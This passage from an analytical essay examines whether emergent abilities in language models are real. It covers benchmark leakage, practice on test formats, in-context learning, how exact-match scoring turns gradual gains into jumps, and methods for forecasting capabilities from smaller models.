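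Larger models did better on the puzzle, and the three best were among the largest available, but even these were unreliable. Benchmark scores were also poor predictors of performance on the puzzle. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, made by training a Qwen model on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, scored 94% on a set of competition maths problems but 0.3% on a version of the puzzle about friends instead of siblings.

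Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that leaked test problems explain some of the gap between models' benchmark scores and their performance on the puzzle. They published the puzzle in May 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. The new model solved the original almost every time but often failed on a close, still unpublished variant that mentions both Alice and Bob. To see whether a leak could produce this pattern, the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on examples of the original puzzle. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to nearly perfect on most versions of the original, but it still did badly on the variant.

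Critics of language models risk affirming the consequent here if they infer a leak from this pattern. A leak would produce it, but Claude might also have found the variant harder, as other models found some versions harder than others. A month is also very little time for a puzzle to get into a model's training data. The experiment does show that a model can master one form of a problem through practice without being able to solve a closely related one.

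Further training could also raise scores more than greater size does. On three harder or less familiar versions of the puzzle, most of the reasoning models with 32 billion parameters averaged between 30% and 60%. Conventional models averaged below 20%, including a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their problems are not very diverse. The models they tested also date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may be more reliable.

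### Practice on the task

A model can benefit from practice without seeing any questions from the test, just as someone who has taken many multiple-choice exams knows how they work even when every question is new. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this kind of practice "training on the test task", and they don't consider it cheating. Some developers include questions with answers in their training text. Others try several mixtures of text and keep the one with the best benchmark scores.

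The researchers tested 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. None had received further training as a chatbot. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention these practices, by fitting this formula:

$$A = r + \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta n$$

Here $A$ is the model's accuracy, $r$ is the score from guessing, and $C$ is the training compute. Accuracy stays at the guessing level until $\log C$ reaches the threshold $c_e$, then rises at a rate $\alpha$. Since $n$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, $\theta$ is the advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same compute.

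The newer models' advantage over the older ones was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave all 56 models the same extra practice, with about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems before GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the advantage almost disappeared.

They also produced a similar gap on purpose by giving extra practice to copies of the older models but not to the originals. This gap also closed when they later gave both groups further practice.

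| Models compared | Gap on MMLU (points) | Gap on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same models after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without practice | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| Both groups after further practice | 0.6 | 0.6 |

So much practice could also hide a real difference. Two students who get the same marks after the same intensive course may not have known equally much beforehand. This is a serious worry for GSM8K, because 600,000 maths problems may teach a good deal of maths as well as familiarity with the test. Equal scores after practice therefore show only that practice could have caused the gap.

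Another experiment avoids this problem because it changes only how the questions are asked. ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, both offer four possible answers. Testers usually don't list the options in the prompt, but check which one the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Tested this way, older and newer models with equal compute scored about the same on both tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then listed the options in the prompt, as MMLU does, and had the models choose one. The newer models scored 12 points higher than the older ones on ARC Challenge and 11 points higher on HellaSwag.

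The questions were the same in both formats, so the newer models could hardly have gained this lead by memorising them. These models were better at answering multiple-choice questions. When the testers made the reverse change on MMLU and stopped listing the options, the newer models' lead fell from 7 points to less than one. On this evidence, the newer models' higher MMLU scores don't mean that they knew more than older models trained with the same compute.

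Practice also changes the scale at which an ability seems to emerge. The researchers gave the older models increasing amounts of multiple-choice practice. At each stage, they estimated how much training compute a model needed to score above chance on MMLU. They also used $R^2$ to measure how well a straight line fits accuracy against the logarithm of compute, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Practice questions | Compute needed to beat chance (FLOP) | Fit of a straight line ($R^2$) |
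|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

The threshold fell by a factor of 23. For Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile, it moved from the 6.9-billion-parameter model to the 410-million-parameter one. Before practice, every Pythia model scored no better than chance on MMLU, whatever its size. After practice, their scores improved with compute much as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 did.

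This weakens one of the best-known examples of emergence. A small model is unlikely to learn history, law and medicine from 64,000 practice questions. The questions probably taught it to use what it already knew to choose from a list, so much of the MMLU threshold comes from the test's multiple-choice format. Wei and colleagues had suggested that models might need to pass a certain scale before they could answer knowledge questions on a wide range of subjects.

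Size still matters after practice, though. After 64,000 practice questions, models below the new threshold still did no better than guessing, and above it, accuracy rose with compute. Practice alone also can't explain the differences within the GPT-3 family, because all eight models had much the same practice. It better explains differences between families. PaLM with 62 billion parameters may have beaten larger models on some BIG-Bench tasks partly because its training text included more relevant practice.

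Comparisons between companies' models are also less reliable than they look. In a longer version of the paper, giving the 56 models equal practice changed their GSM8K rankings by an average of 7.7 places, and one model's by 21. In a chart that combines several model families, an apparent effect of scale may therefore be partly due to some developers having prepared their models for the test.

### Examples in the prompt

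In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, such as the 50 solved sums that GPT-3 received. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) argue that this ability confounds claims of emergence. A test with examples in the prompt measures both how well a model learns from them and whether it already had the ability being tested. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, can also help a model work out what a test requires.

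Lu and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to separate these effects. In an early version of the paper, they reported that only 2 of 14 supposedly emergent tasks still showed emergence after they removed both kinds of help. They concluded that in-context learning was the main source of emergent abilities.

Their result is a good reason not to count each task as a separate ability. A model may get better at unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and adding numbers all because it has become better at following examples.

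Even if in-context learning explains the scores, size still matters. All eight GPT-3 models received 50 examples, but only the largest could use them to add three-digit numbers reliably. We would still need to know why larger models are better at in-context learning. That ability may improve steadily with size and so not be emergent itself, but then the sudden rise in addition scores would still need an explanation.

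The 50 examples in the prompt can't have supplied most of the answers in three-digit addition, since there are a million possible sums. They can show the model which operation to perform and how to write the result. Brown and colleagues found that even without examples, the largest GPT-3 got 34% of these sums right. It got 66% with one example and 80% with 50.

Instruction tuning cannot explain GPT-3's original results, because OpenAI had not yet instruction-tuned the model. Wei and colleagues report that in another model family, instruction tuning made models with up to 8 billion parameters worse and helped only at around 100 billion. Another team soon obtained the benefit in smaller models with a different design. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step also helped only at around 100 billion parameters in the models Wei and colleagues surveyed. These techniques can account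 for some of the jumps, but in these cases they worked only above a certain model size, which better methods could lower.

The early version of Lu and colleagues' paper also treated the lack of emergence as a sign that language models have no hidden dangerous abilities. That doesn't follow, because even if a model needs to see a few examples before it can do something harmful, anyone who has the examples can put them in the prompt.

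### Problems without published answers

Fodor thinks these difficulties make benchmarks a poor measure of general ability. He appeals to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, a person's IQ score predicts their performance on other tasks less well after they have been coached for the test. Developers can prepare a model for a test far more thoroughly than a coach can prepare a person, because they choose the model's training text, design and settings as well as its exercises.

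In February 2025, Fodor argued that reasoning models had not solved the problem. Developers train these models on problems from subjects such as maths and programming, using reinforcement learning, which makes successful outputs more likely. The models produce long chains of steps, and sometimes many candidate solutions, before they answer. Fodor suspected that they were imitating the steps of reasoning without grasping the structure of the problems, and he wanted independent tests on novel problems before accepting claims of general improvement.

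Fodor was not satisfied by FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research organisation. Its answers are numbers, so a model can score well without sound reasoning. OpenAI had also helped to pay for the benchmark and had at least some of the solutions. The technology outlet QbitAI has since reported, in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026), that the best model solved about 5% of the benchmark's hardest tier in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain such a large rise, but the score alone doesn't show whether the model reasoned soundly or whether OpenAI's access to solutions helped it. The new solutions to Erdős's problems are better evidence about reasoning, because mathematicians checked whole proofs instead of final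 numbers.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to the independent test that Fodor asked for. It consists of interactive games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, does not publish the games it uses for official scores. People can solve all of them. The foundation's paper "ARC-AGI-3" (March 2026) reports that the best AI model scored 0.50% around the time of the release. In "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" (September 2026), the foundation gave Astra 62.7% on its Standard harness. This harness, the software that connects a model to the test, is the same for models from every company.

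Astra can't have remembered solutions to games that nobody had published, so this result is strong evidence against the narrow version of Roitblat's paraphrase hypothesis. Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. Fodor points out that OpenAI trained an earlier model, o3, on the public problems from a previous ARC test. Such practice would make Astra's score weaker evidence of general intelligence, but the model would still have to apply what it had learned to rules it had not seen in order to win new games.

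The result doesn't show that larger networks or more pre-training produced the improvement. Developers now combine pre-training with reinforcement learning and long reasoning during the test, and the best scores of March and September came from different companies' models. Scores also depend on the harness, the software around the model. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9%, 37 points higher, with another harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information in the prompt. The GPT-3 models differed from one another in far fewer ways, so they are much better evidence for the effect of size, even though Astra is far more capable.

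Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, objects to how people report such successes. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, and he argues that claims about models discovering new science or reaching human-level intelligence don't yet meet this condition. Outsiders can't search the training text to check whether a result is new, and they often can't repeat the work because companies keep updating their models. Reports may also leave out failed attempts and the conversations in which people guided the model.

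Some recent results meet these standards better than others. The researchers who used Google's agent on Erdős's problems reported how many it had tried, so readers know how often it failed. They also checked its written reasoning for signs of a published proof. A search of the training data would be a stronger check, because a model can draw on a text without mentioning it. An outside organisation ran the ARC-AGI-3 test, but it can't tell what practice OpenAI gave its model.

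Mossel's criticism is about where a result came from. A proof that mathematicians have checked is still valid, whatever the model had read. The missing records matter when someone uses the proof as evidence that the model can reason without help, or that it went beyond its training text.

In her talk *A sanity check on emergent properties*, Anna Rogers argues that if emergence means generalising beyond the training data, nobody has established a case of it, and researchers don't yet have a method for doing so. Her claim seems too strong for three-digit addition, where Brown and colleagues found fewer than 1% of the test sums in the training text. It is more convincing for reasoning in general, because there is no agreed way to decide whether a problem differs enough from everything a model has read. Researchers can look for close copies when the training text is public, as Carlini and colleagues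 could with the Pile, but only the developer can do this for models such as Astra.

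## Are the jumps produced by the scoring, and can they be predicted?

Testers also decide how to score the answers, and a strict scoring rule can make steady progress look sudden. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Stanford computer scientists Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argue that many famous jumps come from the researchers' choice of scoring rule, while the models' outputs improve gradually. In Quanta Magazine (2024), Koyejo called the transition "much more predictable than people give it credit for". Predictability is a separate claim, because a jump could come entirely from the scoring and still surprise forecasters.

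### How strict marking turns a slope into a jump

If a model's loss on a token is $\ell$, it gave that token a probability of $p = e^{-\ell}$, so $p$ rises smoothly when the loss falls smoothly. Suppose that an answer is $L$ tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability $p$, whatever happens on the others. The expected exact-match score is then:

$$\text{exact match} = p^L$$

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

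| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

As $p$ goes from 0.8 to 0.99, the model makes about two fewer mistakes per answer, but its exact-match score climbs from 11% to 90%. The improvement looks much less dramatic with partial credit. Token edit distance, for instance, counts the tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and it falls roughly in proportion to $1-p$.

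Small tests exaggerate the contrast. A model with $p = 0.5$ has a true score of 0.1%, so on a test of 100 problems it would score zero about nine times out of ten, and readers would conclude that it can't do the task at all.

Multiple-choice scoring has a different kind of step, because the model earns full credit if it gives the right option the highest probability and nothing otherwise. Raising that probability from 24% to 27% can turn a failure into a pass, while raising it from 40% to 90% may not change the score. The Brier score avoids this step by adding up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest, so a lower score is better.

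### Testing the idea on arithmetic

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave four models from the GPT-3 family two solved examples each, then asked them to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers. When the answers had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped between model sizes, but token edit distance, calculated from the same outputs, improved smoothly. They then generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ predicts.

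In this experiment, the Stanford team tested models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. In the original GPT-3 results, addition improved most abruptly between 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters, but the team had no 13-billion-parameter model to test. A smooth line through four points can't rule out a jump in the 26-fold gap between the two largest models.

The scores that Brown and colleagues published for three-digit addition allow a rough check. If every answer had three digits and the model was equally likely to get each one right, the accuracy per digit would be the cube root of the exact-match score:

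| Parameters | Whole sum right | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15% | 11% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55% | 18% |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90% | 21% |
| 13 billion | 8.4% | 44% |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 93% |

A random guess at a digit is right 10% of the time. The implied accuracy per digit rose by 10 points as the models grew 54-fold, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and then by 23 points when the size roughly doubled to 13 billion. The assumptions are crude, since many of these sums have four-digit answers, one token can hold several digits, and mistakes probably occur together. But assuming four digits gives the same pattern, with 31% accuracy at 6.7 billion parameters and 54% at 13 billion. Exact-match scoring seems to have exaggerated the jump in GPT-3's addition without creating all of it.

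### Benchmarks and pictures

For BIG-Bench, the Stanford researchers asked which scoring rules the jumps occurred under. They used a measure of suddenness that the benchmark's creators had proposed. If $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ are the scores of successively larger models, then:

$$\text{emergence score} = \pm\frac{\max y_i - \min y_i}{\sqrt{\text{median of } (y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

The formula divides the range of scores by the typical step from one model to the next, and the result is positive if the best score belongs to a larger model than the worst. Eight models that improved by equal steps would get 7. GPT-3's three-digit addition gets 321, because its scores span 80.25 points and the typical step is 0.25 points. That step is only 5 answers out of 2,000, so luck on a few problems could change the result a great deal.

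BIG-Bench has 39 preferred metrics, and at most 5 of them produced possible cases of emergence on this measure. The team also used Wei's hand labels, in which multiple-choice grade and exact match accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities. The strength of that evidence depends on how many tasks used those two metrics. If most did, the two metrics would account for most of the jumps even if the choice of metric made no difference.

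A more direct test used Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were available. The team took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice score jumped and calculated the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared. They also warned that some jumps may be due to chance, because BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family. They put the number at about a million. Their own figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to only 88,000, but that is still enough that some jumps could be flukes.

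Finally, they created jumps on purpose in networks that process images. An autoencoder compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. As the researchers widened the network's narrowest layer, the average error fell smoothly. When they instead counted the pictures whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the score jumped at a certain width. They produced a similar jump in transformers that classified handwritten characters by giving credit only when the network got every character in a set right.

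These experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump without any sudden change in the network. A particular jump in a language model could still have another cause, even if the curve looks the same. The paper says that it doesn't rule out emergent abilities in language models.

### Replies from those who credit scale

Wei and colleagues had already noticed the effect of exact-match scoring in 2022. They found that on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer fell even among small models whose scores stayed flat. They still called scoring without partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation", because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to get a long answer entirely right.

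The step in multiple-choice marking only partly explains the jumps. Each question has its own step, and if the questions vary in difficulty, the steps occur at different model sizes and average out to a slope. For a benchmark score to jump, the answers to many questions have to change from wrong to right at about the same model size, and the marking rule doesn't explain why they would.

After critics began to call emergence a mirage, Wei defended exact-match scoring in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argued that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would do little to show whether the model can add. He agreed that a smoother measure would be very useful if people could use it to predict exact-match scores, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could.

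Wei also pointed to jumps that remain when performance is measured differently. When models transliterate text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss itself has a large kink, and on BIG-Bench, he showed several partial-credit metrics rising sharply at the same threshold. Others objected that researchers test too few model sizes. Wei replied that testing more might reveal a steep slope instead of a jump, but that researchers still couldn't tell from the flat stretch before it where the slope would begin. This reply seems right, and it means that an improvement can be unpredictable even if it isn't sudden.

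On the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compared emergent abilities to an athlete learning to jump over a one-metre hurdle. The height she can reach increases gradually with practice, but her chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. The sharp rise depends on the height someone chose for the hurdle, but she does gain the ability to clear it.

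Barak thinks many useful tasks have a bar of this kind, because one mistake in a long chain of reasoning can ruin the result. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time. People who want the task done care about that difference, so exact match is the appropriate rule even though it produces a steep curve. Barak adds that we often can't divide a task into simpler steps until someone has solved it, so we may not be able to predict which new tasks a model will solve with ten times the compute, even if we can forecast its loss perfectly.

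### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for jumps by plotting test scores against loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On all 12 tests, models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters followed nearly the same curve. A small model trained on more text did about as well as a larger one with the same loss.

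On eight of the tests, scores improved as soon as the loss began to fall. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss.

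They also tested the scoring account on MMLU and C-Eval. The probability that models gave to the right option stayed flat above the threshold, just as accuracy did. The Brier score improved above the threshold, but this need not mean that the models were getting better at picking the right option. A model that gives 100% probability to one of four options at random has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it instead gives each option 25%, its score improves to 0.75, although it is no better at picking the right option. Above the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75.

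This weakens the LaMDA result, because a smoothly improving Brier score could partly reflect models becoming less overconfident. It doesn't settle whether the scoring produces the jump on GSM8K, which Du and colleagues scored only by exact match.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice with multiple-choice questions was enough to lower the threshold on MMLU. But the multiple-choice format can't be the whole explanation, because Du and colleagues found that scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. They suspect that the difference is due to how hard the questions are.

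A loss threshold is more informative than a size threshold because it reflects both the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. But a small error in the loss threshold makes a large difference to the predicted size. For example, under the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model trained on 300 billion tokens would need 2.8 billion parameters to reach a loss of 2.2 and about 12 billion to reach 2.1. Du and colleagues also caution that losses from different training texts or tokenizers aren't directly comparable, so 2.2 is not a universal threshold. They found it by looking at the scores, and they don't explain why it is 2.2 rather than 2.0 or 2.4.

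### What the scoring account explains

The scoring account mainly explains why GPT-3's addition score rises sharply instead of gradually, which is the third of the four questions. The per-digit accuracy figures suggest that it explains only part of that rise.

It helps a little with the second question, about where the threshold falls. With the same accuracy on each digit, a model gets fewer long answers right than short ones, so scores on three-digit sums should rise at a larger model size than scores on two-digit sums, and they did. But the account takes $p$ as given, so it doesn't explain why $p$ was high enough in a network with 13 billion parameters and too low in one with 6.7 billion. It also doesn't explain why a network that learns to predict text becomes able to add, or how it carries out a sum.

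### Forecasting a score from smaller models

An explanation of why an ability appears should make it possible to predict when it will appear, so prediction is a useful test of an explanation. A successful prediction doesn't prove the explanation is right, though. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, and a curve can predict a test score without explaining it.

The scoring account suggests a method of forecasting, which is to find a quantity that changes smoothly in small models, extend its curve, and convert the result into the score that people care about. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of this kind. OpenAI first predicted GPT-4's loss on a collection of its own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It then forecast results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth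 of the compute. It used this formula, in which $C$ is compute and $E_P$ is an average over a group of problems $P$:

$$-E_P[\ln(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. Averaging its negative natural logarithm across problems shows progress long before a model becomes reliable. If a model improves from solving a problem once in 1,000 attempts to once in 100, that problem's value in the average falls from 6.9 to 4.6. An ordinary test with one attempt per problem would usually record a failure both times.

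OpenAI recorded its forecasts before GPT-4's training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the other forecasts were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

This was a success, but it depended on which problems OpenAI included. It estimated pass rates using only problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once, given many attempts. It therefore forecast the growth of an ability that the small models already showed traces of. The difficult cases for emergence are those where small models never seem to succeed. A defender of the scoring account could reply that those models would also succeed with enough attempts, but if they needed a billion, testing this would be too expensive.

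OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, accuracy had fallen as models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecast that extended the earlier curve would have been wrong about the direction.

Later work has tried to measure small traces of ability more precisely. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a 2024 method called PassUntil, which makes the probability of solving an individual problem predictable from small models. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested how far such forecasts reach by repeatedly withholding the models that used the most compute and predicting the largest one's pass rate from the rest. On the benchmark it used, the forecasts were useful when the smaller models had at least about a hundredth of the largest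 model's compute. Below that, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. OpenAI's forecast across a thousandfold gap in compute may therefore have been an unusually favourable case.

### Why multiple-choice scores are harder to forecast

Schaeffer and other colleagues returned to the subject in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), which discusses how to design tests whose scores forecasters can predict. Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the wrong options as well as the right one.

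Suppose a small model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong answer 1%, with the rest going to words that aren't among the options. It passes because the right answer is the most probable option. A larger model gives the right answer 4% and the tempting one 5%. Its loss on the right answer is lower, but it fails the question. To predict the score, a forecaster therefore has to know how the probability of every option will change with scale, even if the probability of the right answer changes smoothly.

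*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes extending scaling laws to task scores as "substantially noisier and less reliable". It cites, among others, a 2025 paper by Lourie, Hu and Cho whose title calls scaling laws "unreliable for downstream tasks". Forecasts based only on pre-training compute also leave out the effect of any further training.

According to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), models of the same size can either reliably solve a task or fail entirely, depending on their random starting weights. For such tasks, a forecast based on size can give only a probability of success.

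### Forecasting an ability before it appears

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues asked whether anyone could predict when models will start to succeed at a task if every existing model still scores at chance. OpenAI's forecast left out this case. The researchers proposed finetuning today's weaker models, which means training them further on the task, and using the results to predict what a later model can do without that training.

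The practice experiments on MMLU suggest why this could work. The more practice the models had, the less compute they needed to beat chance. A forecaster who had only models too small to beat chance without practice could still see this compute threshold rise as practice decreased, and might estimate where it would be with no practice.

Snell and colleagues call their method highly effective and say it predicts the next generation of models from the current one. It requires a known task and training examples, so it can't reveal abilities that nobody has thought to look for. It also treats the model as a black box, so a forecast may be right even if the forecaster doesn't know what changes inside the network.

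Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, instead uses an internal warning sign, the formation of a known component that his small networks need before an ability can appear. He registered his predictions before collecting the data. To check for false alarms, he also built 33 control runs in which the ability could not develop, because he had removed either the necessary data or a necessary part of the network.

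Howe's first rule failed this test, though it would have looked excellent without the blocked runs. In one artificial language, the component was useful for another reason, so it formed anyway and the rule gave a false alarm in all ten blocked runs. This shows that a component can be necessary for an ability without being sufficient. Howe then added a second condition, based on how the components work together, and reports no false alarms in either type of artificial language.

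This comes closer to testing an explanation than extending a curve does, because the forecast depends on a claim about how the ability works. But Howe is a single researcher, his models are small, and his method covers only named abilities whose mechanism is already known. He also notes that the public Pythia models can't be used to check forecasts for individual training runs, because the ability appears in all of them after the same number of tokens.

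### The Stanford method of 2026

Koyejo's group published another approach in 2026, which Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026) announced in May. The paper itself, *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026), borrows from the theory behind standardised exams such as the SAT. The theory gives each test-taker $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each question $j$ a difficulty $z_j$. A third number, $d_j$, measures how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. The probability of a right answer is then:

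$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d_j(\theta_i - z_j)}}$$

If $d_j$ is 1, a model whose ability is 2 units below a question's difficulty has a 12% chance of getting it right. The chance is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal, and 88% when ability is 2 units higher. The group found that ability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. A forecaster can therefore extend the line to estimate a larger model's ability, then predict its benchmark score by averaging its chances of getting each question right.

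This also explains how steady growth in ability can produce either a gradual rise or a jump. If the questions vary widely in difficulty, they become solvable one after another and the average score rises gradually, but if they are all about equally hard, the average rises within a narrow range of compute.

Truong and colleagues tested the method on 6,612 saved versions of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 different mixtures of text. They estimated the questions' difficulty from models trained on five of the mixtures. They then tried to predict which of the other 20 would give the best benchmark scores at 1 billion parameters, using 50 questions from each of ten benchmarks, or 500 questions instead of 37,682.

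| Benchmarks | Result of the Stanford method |
|---|---|
| ARC Challenge, ARC Easy, MMLU | As good as the best older method |
| CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SocialIQA | Better than the older methods |
| BoolQ, HellaSwag, WinoGrande | No useful forecast |

They attribute the failures to questions that are too similar, so each answer gives little information about a model's ability. A change in scoring contributed to the successes. In line with the advice in the 2023 mirage paper, the method uses the probability that a model gives to the correct option instead of counting right and wrong answers.

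The method's measured saving is in the number of test questions, although Stanford HAI says it cuts computational demands by as much as 99% and could save millions of dollars in training costs. Developers still have to train the smaller models, and the largest model in the experiment was tiny by current standards. The method also needs answers from earlier models to estimate how hard each question is, which Truong and colleagues say limits it to established benchmarks. It can predict scores on a harder set of questions from answers to an easier one, as it did from ARC Easy to ARC Challenge, but only because other models had already tried the harder set, so it can't predict when a model will succeed at something that no model has attempted.

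### The weak and strong scaling hypotheses

These forecasts are relevant to Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's distinction between the weak scaling hypothesis, that error falls as a power law, and the strong one, that new abilities emerge as error falls.

Evidence could easily contradict the weak hypothesis, which would be false if developers kept adding compute and the error stopped falling. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin give a range of 0.1 to 0.35 for the exponent. Taken literally, this already excludes the 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues found for compute. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the weak hypothesis uninteresting on its own, because people care about the error only if it is connected to what models can do.

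The strong hypothesis is the important one, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nothing could refute it in its current form, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. A proponent can count any ability that a larger model gains as a success, and can say that any ability it lacks needs a still larger model. Making unpredictability part of the definition of emergence makes the hypothesis even harder to test, because proponents then have no reason to commit to a date or a model size. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask researchers to register exact predictions in advance and to use several scoring rules.

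OpenAI's coding forecast meets much of this demand. OpenAI recorded a numerical prediction for a named task before the result was known, and the prediction could have failed, as it partly did on the easiest problems. However, it was about more frequent success on problems that smaller models could already sometimes solve, so it doesn't test whether scale brings new abilities. Forecasts by finetuning are meant to address that question, and Howe's registered predictions address it in small networks. A proponent can now state a falsifiable version of the strong hypothesis for a particular task, which was much harder when GPT-3 appeared.

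If "emergent" means unpredictable, no successful forecast could support the strong hypothesis. Its proponents would do better to drop unpredictability from the definition and keep the claim that a certain amount of scale will produce a certain ability.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin have a second complaint, which better forecasting would not solve. Psychologists trust intelligence tests for people partly because people who score well on one test tend to score well on others. When commentators gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 IQ scores, the models' results lacked the pattern of correlations that makes the tests meaningful for people. Someone could therefore correctly forecast that a model will score 70% on a reasoning test without predicting how well it reasons.

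Proponents could test the strong hypothesis now on narrower skills. They could list tasks on which every current model scores no better than chance, predict the compute at which a model of a given design will succeed at each one, and publish the list before anyone trains that model. They should also include some tasks that they expect to stay at chance, because a forecaster who predicts success on every task will be right about every ability that appears.

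## Can smooth improvement be made of separate skills?

As networks get larger, their loss falls smoothly, but their scores on some tests jump. Researchers have proposed several theories to explain both facts from the same assumptions. In most of these theories, a network acquires separate skills one after another, and the loss averages over so many skills that acquiring any one of them has no visible effect. Such a theory might supply the step between learning to predict text and being able to add, which is missing according to the miracle objection. But if the theory starts from a list of skills and a rule that networks acquire them, it might just assume that step.

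### Skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, called the skills "quanta", after the packets of energy that Max Planck proposed in 1900. A quantum could be a fact, a habit of grammar or a procedure such as addition. The theory makes three assumptions:

1. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which skills it has.
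2. Networks learn the most useful skills first.
3. The frequencies with which text calls on the skills follow a power law.

If we rank the skills by use, the share of predictions that need the $k$-th skill is

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(a+1)}}{\zeta(a+1)}$$

where $\zeta(a+1)$ is the sum of $k^{-(a+1)}$ over all skills, which makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that each prediction needs exactly one skill, and that the loss on it is $h$ without the skill and a lower value, $l$, with it. A network that has learned the first $n$ skills then has this average loss:

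$$L_n = l + (h-l)\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k \approx l + \frac{h-l}{a\,\zeta(a+1)}\, n^{-a}$$

The sum is the share of predictions that need a skill the network still lacks. Replacing the sum with an integral gives the last term, so the loss above the floor $l$ falls as $n^{-a}$.

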